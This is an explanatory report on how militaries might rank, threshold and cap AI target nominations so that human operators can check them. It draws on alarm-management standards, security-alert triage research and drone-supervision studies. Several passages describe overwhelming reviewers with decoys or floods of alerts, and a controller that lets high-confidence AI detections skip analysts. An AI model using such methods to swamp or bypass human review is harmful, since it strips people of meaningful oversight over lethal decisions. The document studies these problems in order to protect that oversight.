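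Suppressing repeats stops the system from reporting the same fact again until something changes or enough time has passed for the operator to forget it. Routing outputs by role also shortens each person's list, but an output that the rules send to nobody, or to someone off duty, becomes a missed detection.

### Estimating whether an alert is worth the interruption

An Army research project combined these methods and counted the alerts that remained. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software that SRI International, a Californian research institute, built with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It helped officers follow hundreds of soldiers and vehicles during an operation. The software held a machine-readable copy of the plan and received the positions of friendly units by GPS and tracks of possible enemies from sensors.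 It issued an alert when events threatened the plan or someone's life.

Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the *value of information*, which is how much a fact would help the user decide something, from the *value of an alert*, which is how much it would help to interrupt the user with that fact now. Information has no value if the user already knows it. An alert can have little value even when the information is useful, because the user may be busy with something more important. An alert can also be valuable when the information is not new, such as when an officer has known a fact for hours but seems to have forgotten it just before a decision that depends on it.

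The software first discarded reports that did not concern the user's part of the plan or that repeated the last report. It compared the rest with what the plan expected, using tolerances that users could change. By default, a unit had to be at least 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late to be worth reporting. The software then checked earlier alerts. After a warning about an enemy, it held back similar warnings about the same enemy for 90 seconds. For alerts about friendly units, it did so for 120 seconds. It treated users as having forgotten any alert more than 12 minutes old, so it did not hold back a new alert because of one that old. It combined related alerts about several subordinate units into one alert about their parent unit. It then gave each remaining alert one of four priority levels that the military already used, the highest of which was "flash".

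Wilkins and colleagues chose levels instead of exact scores because a precise number from an inaccurate model can give a false sense of security. Their software implemented only part of the concept of an alert's value. It did not measure how busy the user was, and it estimated what the user knew only from the alerts it had already sent.

They tested it on a simulated battle with 90 minutes of detailed action. In that time the software received more than 45,000 events and passed about 13,000 to the part that decided on alerts. Officers at three levels of command would have seen these alerts:

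| Type of alert | Battalion (400–600 soldiers and vehicles) | Company (about 100) | Platoon (about 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy near a friendly unit | 33 | 19 | 6 |
| Enemy on a likely approach route | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| Risk of friendly fire | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Activity at a monitored location | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Event that triggers a backup plan | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit off schedule | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Unit out of position | 2 | 1 | 0 |
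| **Total reported** | **78** | **36** | **7** |
| Flash alerts within the total | 26 | 14 | 2 |

The battalion's total covers a longer scenario of 13.5 hours, but all except 5 of its alerts came in the final 90 minutes. The listed alert types account for 74 of the alerts, and Wilkins and colleagues do not explain the other 4.

Routing accounts for much of the difference between the columns. At 08:05 in the simulation, a platoon strayed towards another unit, and both the battalion and the company received a flash alert about friendly fire. Only the battalion was alerted that vehicles had appeared on an approach route, because only its plan mentioned the route. Even so, 73 alerts in 90 minutes is one every 74 seconds, about the pace each member of a 20-person cell would need to keep to meet the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. About a third of the battalion's alerts, 26 in all, were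 flash alerts, and a busy officer could not use the priority levels to choose among them.

The research team and its military advisers judged that the software had reported every important situation. They thought fewer than 10 per cent of the alerts, and none of the flash alerts, had too little value to justify sending. They considered removing more and warned that "further elimination of alerts risks missing a high-value alert". The developers were assessing their own system in one main scenario, and they had no data on how many unwanted alerts would make an officer perform worse or switch the software off. Their warning is still informative because they had already removed nearly everything repetitive or irrelevant, so going further would have meant withholding alerts that might matter.

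### How well AI triage works in practice

Security operations centres offer a larger body of evidence and an extreme version of the problem. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts related to a real attack. Overloaded analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or silencing whole categories of alert, so attacks that score low or fall into a silenced category can be missed.

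Only 9 of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues contain evidence from live operations or real alert data. Only 2 of the 26 studies on triage do, and Ndichu and colleagues helped to write one of them. Most of the others used public test collections, and 5 relied on simulations or other limited data. The survey concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than anyone has validated them in operation.

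Many triage studies also report how accurately the software classifies alerts overall, when an analyst needs to know how many real attacks appear in the part of the list there is time to read. In the example of 300 candidates, software that called all of them false would be 90 per cent accurate but find no genuine ones. The useful figure is the number of genuine candidates in the top 50. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, with the cut-off set at the number of alerts analysts can review in a day. They also recommend training the software on earlier alerts and testing it on later ones. If the dates are mixed at random, the software trains on some alerts that came after those it is tested on, which makes it look better than it is.

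Researchers studying cyber alerts found no public collection of alerts with everything needed to test ranking properly, including analysts' real decisions, details of their investigations and records over a long period. A military collection would be even harder to assemble because a targeting staff often cannot inspect the object it was asked to judge, whereas a company can search its own computers to check whether an alert was real. The cyber research therefore gives good reasons to rank alerts but little basis for predicting how many genuine targets a military ranking would put at the top.

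### Chatbots and target lists

In 2026 an unnamed US defence official told *MIT Technology Review* that the military might use generative AI, such as chatbots, to rank targets. The Ukrainian magazine Фокус described the interview in *Пентагон может использовать искусственный интеллект для выбора целей для атаки* ("The Pentagon may use artificial intelligence to choose targets for attack"). Staff would enter a list of possible targets into a classified system and ask it which to strike first, considering factors such as where aircraft currently are. People would then check the recommendations. The official gave this as an example of how such a system could work, and neither confirmed nor denied that the military already does it.

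Other reports link language models to targeting but do not establish that the models rank targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites several people familiar with US operations who said that tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted data to flag potential targets in the Iran war. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that a version of xAI's Grok had "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley did not explain what the model contributed, and the government had a reason to stress its importance because it submitted his statement to help protect an xAI data centre from a lawsuit. In June 2026 the news site *Defense One* described a planned tool that would offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US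 commanders new target options 'within seconds'*).

A chatbot's ranking would be easy to request but hard to check. The formula in the example of the depot and the launcher gives the same order every time, and an officer can see which number put the launcher first. A chatbot may weigh factors nobody asked it to, and its explanation may not describe how it reached the order. Staff could test it by rearranging the list or changing one irrelevant detail, then checking whether the ranking changes. It would be safer to have the chatbot collect facts about each target and use a fixed formula to rank them. Фокус notes that the output of generative models is easier to obtain than Maven's map data but harder to verify. The official said that ranking by chatbot would save time, but did not say how much it would save after people had double-checked the answers.

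Ranking may affect when the military strikes a target more than whether it does. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery estimated in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* (March 2026) that US forces were processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. If he is right, a low rank often delayed an attack rather than preventing it. The rank could also have determined how much time was left to notice a mistake.

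### Whether ranking narrows a commander's choice

Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that ranking can settle a decision before the commander knows there is one to make. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen that highlights one building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can approve or refuse, but cannot choose an alternative the screen never showed. Talbert distinguishes this from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. An officer with automation bias sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Training officers to be more sceptical may help with that, but it cannot give them options they were never shown. By the same argument, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that "humans make decisions" could be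 true even if software determined what those decisions were about.

Talbert saw a small example in a training exercise, where he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system scanned camera feeds from a hotel for a person who was trying to leave unnoticed. The person left by a side exit, head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that feed low, below others with closer matches. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk. The ranking had kept footage that a threshold might have discarded, but nobody looked at it until the other sensor's report.

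Staff who are short of time will leave some candidates unchecked whether or not software ranks them. Ranking would leave 6 of the 30 genuine candidates unchecked, compared with 25 in random order, but it can miss the same kind every day, while random order misses different ones. Suppose a launcher stays in place for ten days and staff check 50 of 300 candidates each day. In random order, they have an 84 per cent chance of checking the launcher at least once. If the software ranks it 200th every day, they will never check it.

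An enemy can take advantage of the ranking by learning what the software ranks low, or by using decoys to fill the top of the list. Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces and the side that fell for them lost about half its troops. He cautions that the details are limited. In the example of 300 candidates, 25 decoys that outranked everything else would take half of the 50 places. If the genuine candidates were spread evenly through the original top 50, the staff would find 12 of them instead of 24.

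Talbert wants doctrine to state when a system must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer. He accepts that missile defence may leave no time for this, and he does not propose to abandon ranking.

They can show the reasons for each rank. An officer who sees that the depot came last only because it can wait may decide to check it anyway, and one who can re-sort the list by importance will see it at the top. Re-sorting matters more, because explanations of the displayed items don't cover the items further down. Showing reasons also conflicts with another of Talbert's proposals, to hide the system's confidence until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. A compromise would be to show the evidence and the deadline first and the confidence afterwards, although the analyst could still partly infer the system's assessment from an item's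 place at the top of the list.

Another reply is to reserve places for low-ranked items. Suppose the staff fill 45 of their 50 places by rank and draw the other 5 at random from the rest. If the top 45 contain 23 genuine candidates and the remaining 255 contain 7, the random draw will find one of those 7 about once every seven shifts. Filling the same 5 places by rank would find one every shift, although random checks also help estimate what the ranking misses. Reserved places would probably find more if the staff gave them to the best candidate from each neglected area or sensor. In the hotel exercise, a place reserved for the camera that nobody had watched recently might have shown them the side exit.

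Priority can also rise with waiting time, which computer scientists call *ageing*. If the depot's priority starts at 0.43 and rises by 0.05 an hour, it reaches 1.0 in 11 to 12 hours, by which time it ranks above newly arrived lorries that score 0.9. Ageing suits depots and other fixed objects. A launcher may have left during a long wait, so operators should look again with a drone before anyone acts on the old image.

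Ageing works well after a temporary surge, when the staff can catch up the next day. If 300 new candidates arrive every shift and the staff check only 50, the backlog grows by 250 per shift, and old depots eventually outrank new launchers. A limit on how far priority can rise would keep launchers on top, but some depots would then never be checked.

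## Capping the number or pace of outputs

With a threshold or a ranking, the time an operator spends on each output depends on how many there are. If 1,000 outputs reach the screen and the commander wants the list cleared, the staff have to look at each one faster. Supporters of caps would instead decide how long a proper check takes, then show only as many outputs as the staff have time to check.

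### How many outputs a team can check

As an illustration, suppose six operators each work an eight-hour day, spend 70 per cent of it on cases and need ten minutes per case.

6 operators × 480 minutes × 0.7 = 2,016 minutes of checking a day

2,016 ÷ 10 = about 200 outputs a day

If the system shows 1,000 outputs a day instead, operators have two minutes to check each one. Keeping the ten-minute check would take 30 operators. A cell of 20 people, the size of the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting team, could check 672 cases a day at ten minutes each. That is fewer than the Army wants its units to decide in an hour.

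The result depends mostly on how long each check takes. Keeping operators busy 80 per cent of the time would raise the team's capacity only from 200 to 230 outputs a day, while 20-minute checks would cut it from 200 to 100. A commander could estimate the check time by timing unhurried staff in an exercise. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A cap based on 20-second checks would let the six operators receive 6,000 outputs a day and would protect nobody. They could clear the whole list in about six days, compared with six months for ten-minute checks.

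A cap based on how many targets operators can check would not necessarily stop a large air campaign. Stanley said in a sworn account that American forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the war with Iran. Fifteen operators could have checked all of those at ten minutes per target. They would also have had to check the nominated targets that American forces did not strike, and the Pentagon has not published how many there were.

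Outsiders can also check a cap more easily than the care an officer took over a nomination. An auditor can compare the number of outputs with the number of staff on duty and find, for example, that staff had only two minutes for each output.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

It may seem wasteful to leave operators free for 30 per cent of the day. But outputs arrive irregularly and some checks take much longer than others, so a queue forms well before the staff run out of time. In the simplest model, one operator takes outputs in order, they arrive at random, and check times vary widely around their average. Then

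average wait = check time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

For an operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time, the average wait before a ten-minute check begins is 10 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23 minutes. The table also shows the wait when six operators share one queue, calculated using a longer formula with the same assumptions.

| Share of time busy | Cases per operator in eight hours | Average wait, one operator | Average wait, six operators sharing a queue |
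|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34 | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80% | 38 | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 43 | 90 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 46 | 190 minutes | 29 minutes |

Keeping operators busy 95 per cent of the time instead of 70 lets each one handle 12 more cases, but when an operator works alone, cases wait eight times as long on average. These waits are long-run averages, and an eight-hour shift might end before the queue grew that long. If cases arrive faster than the staff can handle them, the backlog keeps growing and there is no long-run average.

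When operators share a queue, outputs wait less because each one goes to whoever is free first. A cap for the whole team therefore works better than a separate cap for each operator, unless each type of output needs a particular specialist.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have used numbers of this kind for decades. An operator in a control room watches hundreds of measurements and gets an alarm when one goes out of range. In 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The UK's Health and Safety Executive concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. One lesson the Institution of Chemical Engineers drew was to limit the number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor. In 1998 explosions at an Australian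 gas plant killed two people. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, an oil and gas industry briefing, reports that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published alarm rates in a guide known as EEMUA 191. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, set out its categories for one operator, adding the two marked with an asterisk to fill gaps:

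| Alarms in ten minutes | Normal operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding* | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with* |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
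| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Operator likely to abandon the system |

ISA-18.2, an American standard, uses similar values of one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. EEMUA issued the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

The limit for upsets is based on handling time. Reising and two colleagues used video of operators in simulator training to estimate that answering an alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier research on mental workload suggested keeping people busy for no more than 80 per cent of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or ten alarms in ten minutes. The calculation for the six operators has the same form.

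Plants do not always meet these targets. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 control consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, but only two came close to the limit for upsets, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The industry as a whole probably did worse, because companies had better records for their better consoles. EEMUA's numbers are design targets rather than strict caps, since no software held back alarms after the tenth. Companies get closer to the targets by removing alarms that need no action and changing alarm settings to suit the state of the plant.

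A later pair of studies at Louisiana State University suggested that operators can handle more. Students running a simulated pipeline answered alarms equally fast at rates from one to ten per ten minutes, and more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 780 seconds and ten minutes has only 600. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by two of the people involved in the studies, calls the EEMUA and ISA numbers conservative. But the operators in these tests had no other tasks, so the safe rate in a real control room is lower.

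At the highest alarm rate, the professionals kept up with important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. This is sensible in a refinery, where most low-priority alarms can wait. It would be a bad habit for someone reviewing target nominations, because mistaken attacks on low-priority targets also kill people.

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would give each member of a 20-person cell about eight every ten minutes, which EEMUA would class as likely over-demanding in normal operation. Reviewing a target is probably harder than answering an alarm. A plant operator knows the equipment and can watch the instruments to see if a response worked, while an analyst may have one image of an unfamiliar object. Armed forces could set a limit the way the industry does, but they would need their own figures for how long a check takes.

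### How many missiles or drones one person can supervise

Researchers on military automation have asked how many vehicles one operator can control. An early formula for robots divides the time a vehicle can safely run alone (the neglect time) by the time an operator needs to deal with it (the interaction time), and adds one:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can fly alone for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, one person could control six. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that this estimate is too high because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for help. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two drones need help, one waits. A drone also waits if the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. If each drone waits ten minutes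 on average, adding that to the ten minutes of attention lowers the limit from six drones to three and a half.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed routes when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons. Counting the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent. The cut was 36 per cent with the most automated version, in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions. Most of the delay came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. A cap calculated only from check times may therefore be too high when operators have several cases open and can overlook one.

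Another simulation tested 42 US Navy personnel who each controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them in flight to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. The results also supported the idea that performance drops sharply when people are busy more than 70 per cent of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies with the same finding. This is the best evidence for the 70 per cent in the capacity sum, but it comes from steering missiles and drones, so applying it to people who study images of possible targets is a guess.

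The number of machines is also a poor measure of the number of decisions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes DARPA field exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of different robots, which was possible only because the commander gave orders to groups. Nominations can't be handled in groups if each one needs its own check.

### Five ways to limit the flow

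Any cap needs a rule for the outputs that exceed it. The software can hold them for later, let them expire when the information is too old, escalate them to another team, or discard them. If 1,000 outputs arrive each day and the cap is 200, holding the rest creates a backlog of 4,000 in five days, which would take 20 days to clear at the capped rate even if no new outputs arrived. Escalation helps only if the other team has time to spare. Discarding is the worst choice, because nobody can later find out what operators didn't see. Letting an output expire but keeping a record of it avoids both the backlog and the loss of evidence.

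The arrangements below are one reasonable version of each design.

| Design | What it limits | What happens to the overflow | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | Total shown to a team in a day | Fixed sites wait for the next day; moving targets expire; urgent cases go to another team | An officer outside the targeting team, with a written reason |
| Cap on open cases | Unfinished cases per operator | The next case waits until one closes, or expires | Shift supervisor, who can also move cases between operators |
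| One case at a time | Each operator sees a single case | The rest wait out of sight or expire | Shift supervisor, to interrupt with an urgent case |
| Minimum viewing time | How soon an operator can approve | Later cases wait; those that become too old expire | Operational commander, for a stated type of emergency |
| Timed release | How many appear in each interval | The rest wait for the next interval or expire | Shift supervisor, if operators are free |

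A daily cap is simple to audit but doesn't prevent bursts. If the cap is 200 and a satellite pass produces 200 outputs at nine in the morning, a launcher found at noon can't be sent to operators that day. Industrial plants have a similar problem with bursts. *Chemical Engineering* describes an alarm system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the level that calls for action, but had long periods when the rate was unacceptable. *Alarm Management by Numbers*, a guide from the equipment maker Emerson, therefore lists separate targets for a day, an hour and ten minutes, and for the share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms.

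Timed release spreads out bursts of outputs. The software could show the team one output every 2.4 minutes, or 200 in eight hours. If 40 arrived at once, the last would appear about an hour and a half later. The wait is no shorter than in an ordinary queue, and the launcher may still leave in the meantime, but operators don't see a growing list and feel pressure to hurry.

A cap on open cases automatically adjusts the pace of new ones to how long each case takes. If cases take 20 minutes each instead of 10, new ones arrive half as often. But an operator who clicks "accept" without looking gets the next case immediately. A minimum viewing time would slow this down, though it wouldn't ensure that the operator examines the case. The delay should apply only to approvals, so that operators can reject obvious false alarms quickly.

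Showing one case at a time fits the finding that people solve complex problems one by one, and it means operators have no other open case to forget. But it makes cases hard to compare. An operator who sees two nominations side by side may notice that both refer to the same lorry. And if a check depends on a second drone flight, the operator has nothing to do until the drone arrives, unless the software lets them put the case aside.

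### What governments and others have proposed

In April 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, made recommendations on military decision support in an annex to its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The ICRC asks developers to design interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming users so much that they can no longer meaningfully engage with it. It also says users should be able to challenge an output. Separately, it asks armed forces to preserve "tactical patience" and suggests slowing down at certain points in planning to leave time for careful thought.

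Neither recommendation sets a number. The first could justify a cap, but a developer could also meet it with better grouping or a clearer screen. Timed release and minimum viewing times could implement the second. For autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, the ICRC asks for a limit on the number of engagements but also gives no figure.

No armed force appears to have published a numerical cap on the AI outputs its operators see, though classified rules may exist. No government or treaty body appears to have formally proposed a cap either. In June 2026, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reported a proposal in the House of Representatives to bring AI systems that support strike planning under governance rules.

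The closest thing to a numerical limit is a minimum time for human decisions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems.

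Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the number. Studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars found that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of the situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. In research on identifying friend and enemy in combat, position reports that arrived about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. This second finding only weakly supports an upper limit, because it concerns outdated information rather than time to think. The article also describes a Patriot operator in the 2003 Iraq war who had less than ten seconds, which was too little time, before the system shot down a British Tornado jet.

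A five-second window might stop a person from approving a strike by reflex, but it would not limit a targeting team's workload. At that pace, the six operators could approve about 24,000 nominations a day. The group calls the window a minimum and expects commanders to require longer where civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

### Arbitrary numbers and quotas

Companies in the 2005 alarm study complained that EEMUA's rates came without context, such as the size of the plant or how much of it was automated. Chemical Processing likewise says that an alarm rate means little without information about the operator's other work. Layout matters too, since at high alarm rates the students at Louisiana State answered faster when the display grouped alarms by priority. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*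 tells companies to consider factors besides the number of alarms.

A cap of 200 would be just as arbitrary if an army applied it to every unit. A cap is easier to defend if the rule fixes the time for checking each case and lets the number of cases vary with their difficulty and the available staff. American pipeline regulations partly follow this approach. Companies must check each controller's workload at least once a calendar year to ensure "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms", according to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Under an equivalent rule for targeting, someone independent would need to set the checking time, because a commander who wants more targets could declare that two minutes is enough.

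Caps can also turn into quotas. If a team usually receives 200 nominations a day and the system finds only 40 good ones on a quiet day, a superior may ask why the team has done so little. The team can easily respond by lowering the threshold until 200 appear. A cap should therefore be used together with a threshold, never in place of one, and reports should not treat unused places as a shortfall. People may still want to fill the quota, even though these rules remove the technical means of doing so.

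### Mass attacks and alert flooding

Caps do the most harm during a major enemy offensive. If 1,000 valid nominations came in, a cap of 200 that suits an ordinary day would withhold 800 of them, and the launchers that operators never saw would keep firing. An offensive is also when hurried checks are most likely to lead to strikes on the wrong people. If the nominations are ranked correctly, the 200 shown should include the most dangerous launchers, which reduces the harm from the cap.

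An enemy could also deliberately fill a daily cap of 200 with convincing decoys. Without a cap, the decoys would take just as long to check, but operators would at least see the longer list and might realise that something odd was happening.

Computer security researchers study alert overload as a problem of attention. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) describe attackers who trigger many harmless alerts so that overloaded operators miss the real attack. They call this an informational denial-of-service attack, after the attacks that overload a website with traffic. Their mathematical model covers both the attacker and the operator, including how expertise and stress affect the operator's work. Inspecting more alerts can produce fewer complete answers, because an operator who keeps turning to new alerts may never finish checking any of them.

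The proposed defence makes some alerts less noticeable for a while so that the operator can finish the current one. The software selects these alerts by category and learns from the results of the operator's earlier inspections. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20 per cent compared with showing alerts in the usual way, so most of the risk remained. No real operators took part, and the simulated attackers followed the model's assumptions. The result supports pacing more than a strict cap, because the less noticeable alerts are still available.

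In the model, when feints are expensive, the attacker does best by mixing them with real attacks and may be unable to afford the most destructive campaigns. A software alert costs almost nothing to trigger, while a decoy that looks like a launcher to several kinds of sensor takes money and effort. Checking each output with a second type of sensor before it takes up a place under the cap would make flooding more expensive.

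Separate caps for each sector would also limit the damage from decoys. Suppose a commander divides the 200 places among eight sectors, with 20 for each and 40 in reserve. Decoys in one sector could then take at most 60 places, leaving 140 for the other seven. However, a real offensive in a single sector would also be limited to 60 places until the commander changed the split.

### Caps that change with the load

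One response to these problems is to recalculate the cap during the day. If two of the six operators leave, the cap falls from 200 to 134. If fighting moves into a city and checks take twice as long, the cap halves. In an offensive, the commander can raise it by calling in trained reserves, as long as the time per check stays the same. A cap that rises simply because more outputs are waiting does not limit how many reach operators.

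IChemE defines an alarm flood as starting when more than about ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending only when the rate drops below five. The gap keeps a system from switching back and forth between normal and emergency settings when the rate hovers around ten. A targeting team could likewise call in reserves when the rate passes one level and send them home when it drops below a lower one.

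A military could also lower its cap, or set it to zero for one type of target, when a review finds that operators have approved too many false nominations. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* points to a similar practice in software companies, which stop releasing new versions of a service when its failures pass an agreed level. Civilian deaths do not automatically suspend the AI tools involved in American operations. Lowering the cap would come too late for the people already hit, and it depends on someone investigating strikes quickly.

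Warnings of incoming attack need a separate channel with no cap. The proposal for a five-second window makes a comparable exception for systems that intercept rockets and shells already in flight, where flight time limits the time to respond. Keeping ordinary nominations out of this channel is difficult. If officers can mark any case as urgent, most of the list will soon end up there, and in the SRI experiment a third of a battalion's alerts already carried the highest priority. A safer rule would admit an output only when a sensor is tracking something in flight towards friendly forces or civilians. The launcher that fired it would still go near the top of the capped queue, even though it may be about to fire again.

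## Two cases against numerical limits: more review capacity, or fewer permitted uses

A cap cuts the number of outputs to what the existing operators can review. Many American officers and officials would increase review capacity instead of cutting outputs. They expect thousands of real targets in a large war and want enough people and software to check them all. Some humanitarian organisations object to a cap because even a limit of 200 a day would let software pick out people to attack, which they would forbid at any number.

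### The military case for volume

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing from the US Army War College but speaking only for themselves, make this argument in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. For two decades American forces mostly targeted individuals and small groups, and a single target could take months to develop. Against a major army they expect thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that can shoot back. Staffs usually plan strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead. A mobile launcher has probably moved by then, so staffs will have to handle more targets during the battle, when any delay for review gives the enemy more time to fire first.

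David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, predicts thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he also blames restrictions for lost lives. He recalls that strict rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, and the case is weak evidence about limits on AI outputs because the commanders already had a target and lacked permission to strike it.

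Waiting sometimes does little harm. Houston Cantwell, another retired general, told the magazine about a night in 2010 when he was flying an F-16 to escort an Army convoy, and the convoy came under fire from buildings in an Afghan town. He and his wingman did not drop their bombs because civilians were nearby. The fire was doing little damage, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

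In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that favours speed in general. Pete Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decision support at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

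The memorandum tells officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how long operations take and how much people use the tools, and to base future funding mainly on usage and effect on missions. It does not mention how many outputs an operator should see. An operator who rejects nominations slowly and carefully would do badly on most of the memorandum's measures. Hegseth also wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to find out whether a threshold or checking time that suited the old model still suits the new one.

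### Letting some detections skip the analysts

Lowrance and colleagues worry about a "human bottleneck". Software could scan satellite images of the area around an enemy base and return thousands of possible targets in seconds, far more than analysts could re-inspect. They propose a controller that decides how much human checking each detection needs.

The controller has two inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100: the model's confidence in the detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A commander might turn the dial down in a crowded city and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Nine rules combine the inputs to set the level of human involvement, which is highest when both inputs are low and lowest when both are high.

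The controller uses *fuzzy logic*, which lets an input belong partly to two categories. In an example that Lowrance and colleagues give, a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate". Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose two of them call for moderate involvement (scored 0.5), one for minimum (0) and one for maximum (1):

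0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5

This result means moderate human involvement. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum involvement. At the minimum level, software does everything until an officer validates the target and authorises fire. At the moderate level, a person also inspects any detection that fails a strict test of confidence or of risk to civilians and friendly troops. At the maximum level, a person verifies every step.

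Because an officer always makes the final decision, skipping the analysts moves work to that officer. Suppose the software detects 3,000 possible targets a day. If analysts inspect all of them and reject half, the officers have 1,500 cases, or 50 hours of work at two minutes each. If the controller sends 2,400 straight to the officers and the analysts reject half of the other 600, the officers have 2,700 cases, or 90 hours, and no analyst has looked at most of them. Lowrance and colleagues would give more officers the authority to approve strikes and let busy teams pass targets to others. At 5.6 hours of casework per shift, 90 hours would take about 16 officers.

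The controller would also fail where the confidence score is wrong. Most errors from the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program, for example, would have bypassed the analysts. Lowrance and colleagues accept that models make mistakes on unfamiliar images, and they want analysts to spot-check raw sensor data for targets the software missed. They had not tested the controller when they proposed it.

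### Machine-run checks

Software can run some checks on every nomination without adding to anyone's queue. Palantir engineers described one such check to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The software searches within a chosen radius of each proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other places where civilians may be. It checks the data sets the commander selects and always checks the No Strike List, a global list of certain civilian facilities. Commanders can require several such searches at different points in the process.

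The search works as well on the thousandth nomination as on the first, while a tired analyst might not. But it can miss a clinic that opened last month if the No Strike List is out of date. Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations, social media pictures and reports from aid groups, and using AI to read them. Users can confirm or reject the signs of civilians that the AI finds. Better data would make the check safer, but it would also give the operator a second set of AI outputs to judge.

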